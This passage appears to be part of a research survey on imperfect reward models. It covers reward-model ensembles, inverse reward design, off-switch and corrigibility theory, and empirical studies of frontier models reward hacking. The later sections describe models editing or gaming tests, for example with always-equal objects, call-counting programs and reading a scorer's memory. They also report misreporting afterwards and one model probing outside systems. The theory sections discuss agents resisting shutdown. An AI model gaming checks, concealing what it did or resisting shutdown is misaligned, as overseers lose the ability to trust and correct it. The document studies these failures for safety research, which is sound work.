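Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models on human comparisons. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* contained five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a *finetune ensemble* contained five that shared a pretrained model.

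(Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one model's scores can all be higher than another's without any real disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that kept scores near zero, because otherwise the lowest or median score would mean little.)

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but they differed when responses were optimized against them. On two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. When one model picked a winner, models that shared its pretraining also tended to overrate that response, while models with other pretraining seeds scored it much lower. Fine-tuning apparently leaves much of how a model represents text unchanged, so models with the same pretraining make similar mistakes.

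The pretrain ensembles therefore helped more. On Reddit post summarization with the largest reward models, best-of-n responses beat the starting policy's responses 90% of the time with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 85.3% with a single model. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores mattered less. Taking the mean was usually the best option or close to it, and taking the lowest score generally did worse than the alternatives.

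But even the pretrain ensembles didn't prevent several hacks:

- An assistant trained to be helpful put about half its answers in list form. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

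Annotators had shown no preference for the lists, so the models probably didn't learn this error from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same direction. Like a labelling error, an extrapolation error can therefore be a *common-mode error*, one that every model in the ensemble shares.

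The evaluation had a similar weakness. It detected less reward hacking when it used a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons than when it used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on them.

### How well disagreement tracks error

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found that disagreement among reward models was a weak guide to their errors. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, giving each a new output layer and a different random half of the comparisons. The models' average prediction was well calibrated. The researchers also used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label, repeatedly taking the one out of 16 that the models disagreed on most, until they had 4,096. A reward model trained on these was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

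To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with samples from a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error rose from 0.25 with three models to a maximum of 0.36 with 42. Even the maximum explains only about 13% of the variation. The researchers suspected the models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' later results fit this explanation.

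No newer method is a clear replacement. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared reward models that estimate their own uncertainty and found that the best method varied from case to case.

### Shared error and visible error

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Afrin and Shihab give a precise account of what disagreement measures. They write each judge's score as

score = true quality + an offset for the prompt + an error that depends on the response.

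Each judge's error is the average error of all the judges plus that judge's deviation from the average. Averaging the scores cancels the deviations but leaves the average error. If the judges have the same offset, their disagreement (the variance of their scores) depends only on the deviations.

Suppose there are J judges, each with an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Then

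error variance of the mean = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

effective number of judges = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The effective number is how many judges with independent errors would give an equally reliable mean. For five judges with σ² = 1:

| Correlation | Error variance of the mean | Effective judges | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 |
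| 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.16 |

The error variance of the mean and the expected disagreement add up to σ². So if the judges' individual quality stays the same, more disagreement means a more reliable average. Disagreement is a warning only when it rises because the individual errors have grown. With σ² = 3 and a correlation of 0.8, the expected disagreement would be 0.48, as in the middle row, but the mean's error variance would be 2.52 instead of 0.52. Someone who saw only the disagreement could not distinguish these two cases.

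Adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because as their number J grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, no panel can be equivalent to more than 1.25 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 and an effective number of 2.18. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, with an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Choosing judges from different developers or model families may therefore help, but they can still make the same mistakes.

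Voting can still remove errors that vary from one verdict to the next. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), a single judge's verdict differed from the majority of five in 8.2% of cases, and training on the majority verdict raised a research agent's score from 25.2% to 27.2%.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores cannot reveal the shared error. If an adjustment averages zero over the responses to a prompt, one can add it to each response's supposed true quality and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any of the scores or the disagreement among them. Moya and colleagues proved this limit for a single verifier, and this result extends it to a panel.

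### Searching against an ensemble

Suppose best-of-n selects from K responses by the judges' mean score. Afrin and Shihab assume that the judges' errors are jointly sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a suitable normal distribution. If v is the variance of that distribution for the mean's error, the average overstatement of the chosen response is at most

average offset + √(2v log K).

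Its true quality is on average at most 2√(2v log K) below that of the best of the K responses. Offsets don't affect this second bound because they shift every response to a prompt equally.

For five judges with normally distributed errors, σ² = 1 and no offset, the limit on overstatement with 32 responses is 1.18 if the errors are uncorrelated and 2.41 if their correlation is 0.8. Increasing the number of responses, K, to 1,024 multiplies both limits by √2, because log K doubles and the limit grows with its square root. Sampling more responses therefore adds error slowly, provided the tail assumption holds.

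A small variance isn't enough to justify that assumption. If all five reward models share the running example's error, its variance under the reference policy is about 0.225. Using this as v gives a limit of about 1.8 for 1,000 responses, but the actual average overstatement is 9.5. The smallest v that satisfies the assumption is about 16, which raises the limit to about 15. That is the full overstatement, so the limit doesn't help. The guarantee can also fail when a policy trains against the judges, because training may move the policy toward responses on which the judges' errors are no longer centred on zero.

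### Two outside measurements

Measuring the shared error requires an *anchor*, an estimate of quality from outside the panel. If the anchor is a stronger judge, its mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. Independent noise of variance τ² in the anchor adds τ² to the apparent error variance of the panel's mean score but doesn't change the disagreement among the reward models.

Afrin and Shihab address this by using two anchors. They subtract each anchor from the panel's score and compute the covariance between the two sets of differences. The anchors' errors cancel in this covariance if they are independent of each other and of the panel's errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the single-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as the anchor's noise increased, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

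Real anchors are unlikely to be so independent. If an anchor shares the panel's mistake, subtracting it removes the shared error and makes the panel look better than it is. The choice of anchor also matters, since two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing different kinds of measurement, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge, which are audits in the sense of the earlier section.

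In audits of real reward models, four judges from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. A separate test on mathematics problems used a panel of five judges to choose among 32 responses.

| Rule | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Worst case | 10.8% |
| Disagreement penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights chosen to reduce shared error | 10.8% |

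None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable, but the test had limited power to distinguish between the rules because the small language model that wrote the answers produced a correct one for only 41% of the problems. The full panel beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points and reduced overstatement.

Afrin and Shihab also turned the two-anchor check into a formal limit on the error that search can expose. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. In all 855 combinations they tried, the resulting limit was no tighter than the known range of the scores. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimated variance would take about 100,000 pairs.

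### Abstaining when the models disagree

If two reward models give the same answer different scores on the same scale, at least one of them must be wrong. That is a good reason for a policy to decline to answer or pass the decision to someone else. But disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong or whether their average score is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right than disagreement is that one is wrong, because all the models may make the same error.

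Suppose a policy in the running example samples from the reference policy whenever the reward models disagree about its preferred answer. If their faulty scores for that answer are 14, 8, 5, 2 and −4, the policy earns 0.43 instead of the −10 it would get by maximizing the mean. If all five scores are 5, the models agree, so the policy gives its preferred answer and earns −10.

In Kohli's results on 1,000 ordinary questions, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Abstaining whenever the judges disagreed would have avoided about 90% of the panel's errors, but left 68% of the questions without a verdict. Unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9.1% of the time, far more than the roughly 0.02% expected from independent judges.

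However, no optimizer had selected those questions. Training a policy with a penalty for disagreement favors answers that all the models overrate, because the penalty does not catch those errors. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes a related point about failure detectors, whose statistical guarantees hold for a fixed policy but weaken once the policy trains against the detector. It recommends rescoring each checkpoint with a panel of verifiers not used in training. This can expose errors peculiar to the training verifier, but not errors that the new panel shares.

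*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of deferring during training. They measured uncertainty using one model's estimate of how far a pair of responses lay from its training data, not disagreement within an ensemble. They sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger and slower judge. On RM-Bench, a difficult test for reward models, sending 44% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 77.1%.

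The benefit to the trained policy was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, the policy's win rate rose from 28.1% with no deferral to 29.8% when about 18% of pairs went to the stronger judge, compared with 28.5% for random deferral. The method relies on the stronger judge being right where the reward model is unsure, and it never sends that judge the pairs on which the reward model is confidently wrong.

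Teaching the policy itself to abstain is difficult even with a reliable grader. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model solving school mathematics problems received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The model was initially right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so its break-even λ was about 2.3. With penalties below that, it kept answering, even on most of the problems where its chance of success was too low to justify it. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had originally solved in all eight attempts.

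When a language model supplies the reward, its strictness also matters. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that judges without a reference answer needed a strict threshold to teach abstention, and that a higher reward for "I don't know" was generally not an adequate substitute.

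## Treating the reward as evidence of intent, and asking for help

The rules so far treat a score as a measurement of true reward. But designers also chose the reward function. They wrote or trained it with certain situations in mind, and kept it because it led to good behaviour there. A policy that can identify those situations can infer where the reward is weak evidence of what the designers wanted.

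*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function leaves out lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain detector gives a meaningless reading and the reward is arbitrary. A reward function that penalized lava would have led to the same behaviour on every map Alice tried, so her choice isn't evidence that she is happy for the robot to drive through lava.

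### Inferring the true reward

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose proxy rewards that work well in the training environment. If the true reward were r, the probability of choosing a particular proxy would be proportional to

exp(β × average of r over the behaviour that the proxy produces in training),

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule turns this around:

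probability that r is the true reward ∝ prior probability of r × exp(β × the same average) / Z(r).

Z(r) sums the exponential over every proxy the designer could have chosen. Without it, a reward function that gave high values to all behaviour would look like the best explanation of any choice.

In the running example, suppose the policy starts out thinking faulty answers are equally likely to be worth 5 or −10. If the designers tested the grader only on choices between good and ordinary answers, it led to good answers under both hypotheses, so the odds stay even. A faulty answer is then worth −2.5 on average, so the policy gives good answers and earns 1. This calculation doesn't use the grader's margin of ±0.1.

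The result is very different if the tests included faulty answers and the designers kept the grader anyway. Suppose their only alternative was a grader that would have led to good answers. With β = 1, designers who valued faulty answers at 5 would choose the actual grader 98% of the time, while designers who valued them at −10 would choose it about once in 60,000 times. The policy therefore assigns odds of about 59,000 to 1 that faulty answers are worth 5 rather than −10, so it gives faulty answers and earns −10.

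Inverse reward design can therefore protect against extrapolation error, but it can make a labelling error worse because it treats the designers' approval as evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model leaves out systematic mistakes by the designers. The method also needs an accurate record of what the designers tested and a prior that includes something close to the true reward.

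### Lavaland

Maximizing the average over possible reward functions is the same as maximizing a single averaged function, so it ignores how much they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. The worst case depends on what each function scores as zero. If one action always scores zero, a worst-case planner rejects any alternative that scores below zero under even one sampled function. In their preliminary tests, assigning zero reward to the average features of the training behaviour worked best.

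The researchers tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, and the researchers counted how often the robot entered it. In one version, the reward function had a separate weight for lava that training never tested. In another, two sensors agreed throughout training, but on lava, one sensor's readings matched grass and the other's matched the target. In the harder versions, the robot received only 50 numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava.

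The robot entered lava less often than one that maximized the proxy reward as written. Every method did worst when the reward was based on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, which is the closest the experiment came to a confidently wrong grader.

Worst-case planning also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to solving this, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explores that idea.

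### The off-switch game

Whether an agent has any reason to ask depends on what it believes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to maximize a person's reward but may not know what that reward is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The gain from letting the person decide is

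average of (value × probability that the person allows the action) − the larger of the action's average value and 0.

Suppose an agent is considering the answer that scores 5 and thinks it is worth either 5 or −10. The table gives the agent's expected reward.

| Confidence that the answer is worth 5 | Act at once | Let a perfect judge decide | Let a judge who errs 10% of the time decide |
|---|---|---|---|
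| 80% | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 4.85 | 4.95 | 4.45 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

At 80% confidence, the agent gains 2 points by waiting for a perfect judge, who blocks the answer if it is bad, but at 100% it gains nothing. With the fallible judge, the agent prefers to act immediately when its confidence exceeds about 95%. The penalty for asking also has to be small, since at 99% confidence even a perfect judge adds only 0.1 points.

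An agent that takes the grader's 5 ± 0.1 literally is in the bottom row, so it has no reason to ask. If the answer is really worth −10, the agent gets −10, whereas waiting for the fallible judge would have limited its average loss to 1. Such an agent therefore has no incentive to ask when the grader is confidently wrong.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Designers therefore can't solve the problem just by making the agent less certain. Its uncertainty has to come from a source other than the grader, such as audits or a record of what the designers tested.

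The person also needs to know enough to judge. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Code that is wrong for the system can fail harmlessly or cause a crash. The best average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, but 1.75 if it runs the less dangerous code without asking and asks only about the more dangerous code. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses even a perfectly rational user. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less.

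### When the agent's model is wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can violate this assumption. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, but the agent considers both equally likely. The agent's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes the agent value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

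If θ is 1 and the sign is wrong, the agent expects 54 and the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person orders. An instruction to shut down doesn't help if the agent treats it as evidence about θ, because the agent doesn't doubt the sign, and the faulty function rates the risky action above shutdown for both values of θ.

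A hard-coded shutdown command helps. The person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if the agent can avoid the states in which the command works. Rewarding the agent for shutting down makes it shut down even when its reward function is correct. If shutdown instead gives the agent the reward it would have earned by continuing from that state, a tiny benefit from avoiding the shutdown button is enough to make the agent avoid it.

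Carey therefore argues for a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, and for an agent with no incentive to remove it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes another proposal to Thornley, which is to build agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs and so would not need to be uncertain about their goals. Both approaches still require a person to notice that something is wrong, but they suit a confidently wrong grader better than the off-switch game does because neither relies on the agent doubting its reward.

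### Fully updated deference

An agent might also learn what it needs from people and then stop deferring to them. In the table, an agent that is 80% confident expects 3.4 if the fallible judge decides. It would expect 4 if it could disable the off switch, find out for certain what the answer is worth and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this limitation of their game, in which the agent can learn only from the person's decision.

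*Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from MIRI, turns this into a general objection. An agent that is uncertain about its goal does best by gathering all the available evidence and then pursuing the goal it infers. It averages over any uncertainty it can't resolve, and from then on behaves like an agent with a fixed goal. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. The objection matters when the goal it will eventually infer is wrong.

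*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out the true one. While uncertain, it would act cautiously and ask permission, even to continue observing if that might do harm. Yudkowsky answered that the problem doesn't require certainty, because the agent stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering. He expected any learning rule that people can now state to leave it far from human values at that point. The essay identifies the central question as whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct.

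When a grader is confidently wrong, the answer depends on the source of the error. New observations can correct an extrapolation error, which supports Russell's position. If the error is in the labels, each new label from the same annotators reinforces it, so an agent that assumes the labels are honest reports of quality will never recover. To meet Russell's condition, the agent then needs both a prior that allows for biased annotators and some evidence from another source.

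### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that is cautious about anything unprecedented. It considers many world models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also has a mentor, who can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

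1. Keep the most probable world models until together they cover more than a fraction p of its belief.
2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models, and call that reward Y.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculate X, the reward the mentor would earn in that world.
4. Let the mentor choose the action if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, or if Y is 0. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

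The worst case here covers the consequences of actions, while the pessimistic imitator in the section on KL penalties applies a similar worst case to models of a person.

Cohen and Hutter prove two main results, assuming that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models. The first is that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability of asking falls to zero.

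The other result is about safety. For an event that has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − p)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world model. The constant c compares it with the prior of an altered model that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Past observations can't distinguish these two models. If p is high enough, the agent keeps the altered one, under which causing the event is worth nothing. It then chooses something else or asks the mentor.

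The designers don't have to describe the event, and the mentor doesn't have to recognize it as dangerous. But p may have to be extremely high. If w is 10% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires p to be at least 99.9999%. The event must also be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

If the mentor in the running example never gives faulty answers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly won't either, whatever score the grader would give them and however large the margin. Suppose instead that the mentor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a faulty answer to each question. After 1,000 questions, there is a 63% chance that it has given at least one. If it has, the grader will have given that answer its highest reward. That observation rules out the altered model, and the theorem no longer protects against faulty answers. The performance result doesn't help, because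 it is about the reward the agent receives, which here comes from the grader.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism could discourage an agent from taking over its own reward channel. In one world model, reward might be the number typed at a keyboard, and in another, the operators' satisfaction. If the agent keeps both models, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value because the second model predicts little reward for it. They don't consider the matter settled.

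The agent is a theoretical ideal, and computing its beliefs is infeasible unless the set of models is very simple. The safety bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the guarantees about reward and about asking for help hold only in the long run. They don't limit how many questions the mentor must answer before the agent becomes self-sufficient, so nobody could use them to estimate how much of the mentor's time the agent would need.

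### Learning from a mentor without a grader

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that never observes a reward. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The goal is to keep the total probability of catastrophe close to the mentor's. Even a 0.1% risk at every step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a low average risk isn't enough.

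To avoid asking for help every time, the agent has to apply what it learned in one situation to others. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is nearly as good as using the mentor's action for the current one. Under this assumption, the loss is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

Even then, they prove that in general an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes, their algorithm brings both the extra risk and the rate of asking toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have permanent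 effects. There, total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time.

No error in a grader can mislead this agent, but it also can't use a good grader to improve on its mentor. It depends instead on judging reliably which tasks are similar. Two programming tasks might look almost identical but differ in one requirement that makes the mentor's solution to the first disastrous for the second. The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so if the mentor is one of the annotators who mistook faulty answers for good ones, the agent will learn to give faulty answers too.

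## What current models do when they notice a faulty grader

The rules in the earlier sections don't give the policy its own estimate of which answers are good, but language models often have one. A model can read both the task and the tests, and if the two conflict, it has the kind of outside information to which Moya and colleagues' limits don't apply.

Noticing the fault helps only if the policy then declines to exploit it. Suppose the policy in the running example would otherwise always give faulty answers. It notices the fault with probability p, and once it has noticed, it declines with probability d and gives a good answer instead. Its average true reward is

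pd × 1 − (1 − pd) × 10 = 11pd − 10.

If both probabilities are 90%, the policy still earns about −1.1. To match the reference policy's 0.43, it has to notice and decline about 95% of the time.

Reporting a faulty grader is a separate ability. A report doesn't increase the reward for the current answer, but it lets the designers repair the grader before it scores the next one. Studies of current models often measure just one of these abilities, and a good result on one is weak evidence of the others. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the related point that an agent that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes the harm and goes ahead.

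### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of two standard programming benchmarks so that no correct program could pass. They used 103 hard competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bugs in real open-source projects from SWE-bench. In the *one-off* version of each task, one test expects a wrong result, such as 5 where the right answer is 4. The *conflicting* version includes both the wrong test and the right one, so the tests contradict each other.

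The model had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a flawed one. Passing therefore required breaking the instructions, so the cheating rate is the share of tasks passed. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting version, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. The models cheated much less on the competition problems, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of the one-off ones.

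The cheating rate measures whether models decline to cheat. It doesn't directly show whether they noticed the conflict, but some of their methods make it hard to doubt that they did. Besides editing the tests, models wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, and programs that counted how many times the tests had called them so they could return a different answer the second time. It is difficult to write a program like that without realizing that the tests disagree. Other cases are less clear. Opus 4.1 once defended a wrong result as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

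The wording of the instructions strongly affected cheating on the simpler tasks. When prompts included little beyond instructions to implement the function and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting competition problems. The strict prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's only to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

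### A way to stop

In those SWE-bench runs, the model had been told to stop if it found a flawed test, but stopping didn't end the task. After each failed submission, it received the test results and another turn. Zhong and colleagues then let the model end the run at once by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original, sound tasks dropped slightly.

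This experiment doesn't separate declining to cheat from saying so, because a model that raises the flag can no longer cheat. It also suggests that much of the cheating happened because the models lacked an alternative. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* reports a similar pattern in preliminary experiments with chess and tic-tac-toe, where GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less when they had a viable alternative, and more as the alternative got worse.

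The off-switch game in the previous section predicts that an agent certain of its reward will never ask for help. But the flag seems to have worked without making the models less certain that the tests rewarded passing. Presumably they had also learned to follow instructions, and the flag gave them a practical way to do so.

Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also made the models worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved legitimate performance and stopped the models from editing them, but the models could still write programs that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

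### Telling models not to cheat

Earlier in 2025, instructions had looked nearly useless. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled a step the scorer needed for timing.

METR asked o3 whether one of its hacking plans matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks did match. The "no" answers show that o3 could recognize the conflict when asked, but because METR asked after o3 had made its plan, they don't show that it had recognized the conflict before acting.

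METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often its first response described a plan to hack. The rate was 80% with the original prompt. Rogero reproduces METR's figure of 95% for a prompt that asked o3 to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The difference between 16 and 19 runs is too small to show that the request backfired, but there is no sign that it helped. METR describes the effect of such instructions as nearly negligible. o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

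A larger test a year later, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found that warning models against cheating had more effect. It gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Without any warning, the average cheating rate was 33.0%, and 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under it. Models also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the infrastructure around the test.

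METR and Kouremetis used different models and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. The strictest prompt also threatened automatic failure in addition to explaining what the designers wanted. That threat changes what the model predicts the grader will reward, so a model that optimizes only for a high score would also have reason to obey the prompt.

### What models say afterwards

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most complete measurements, covering noticing, declining and saying so in one set of tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines tasks in which a model must find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated system, within set limits. A second language model checked each run for actions outside those limits. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports these rates from 475 runs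 per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The rates are lower bounds because the second model may have missed some violations.

To study what the models noticed, AISI read their chains of thought, the reasoning they write while working. Often the reasoning didn't mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The lack of a mention isn't good evidence that a model failed to notice, because Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes and rarely wrote any about the action in question.

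When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been an honest mistake. Asking a model directly is also an easier test of disclosure than waiting for it to volunteer the information.

AISI once ran an accidental version of ImpossibleBench, a misconfigured task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying until it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it would have been much more useful for the model to report that the task seemed broken.

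It also matters who learns about a fault. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models, in which the agents could read their teammates' submissions. When the agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without an example to copy, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Vaid showed agents cheats rather than warnings about them, so the result doesn't prove that reporting a fault spreads cheating. But it is a good reason to send reports to someone who can repair the grader, and to keep working examples of cheats out of records that other agents read.

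### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Two models can reward hack equally often for different reasons. One may have a narrow habit, such as skipping any test that fails, because training happened to reward it. The other may be *reward-seeking*, meaning that it does whatever it believes the grader rewards. The LessWrong essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* calls these patterns reflexes and flexible pursuit, and argues that many of the problems people now report look like reflexes.

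A reward-seeking model doesn't necessarily hack its grader. If the grader rewards good answers, the model gives good answers and behaves just like a model that wants to help. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

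Fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers, changed the model's beliefs. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or treat it as a test. The documents described what different authorities prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't just copy the behavior from them.

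Early trials revealed a complication. A model that read about one authority's preference often inferred that other authorities shared it, so a model that wanted to please users might follow the grader on their behalf. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, called a comprehension, while users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

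log-odds of a comprehension in the first copy − log-odds of a comprehension in the second.

A positive result means the model sided with the grader. Log-odds make it possible to compare common features with rare ones.

They applied this to four checkpoints saved at successive stages of the training run that gave o3 its capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three matters of coding style, both directions, and every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law). Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader over each of the other three authorities grew during training. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to everything they read. The growth was clear on short Python problems but mixed on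 longer agentic ones.

Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In that test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool, and the model must break the promise to complete the task.

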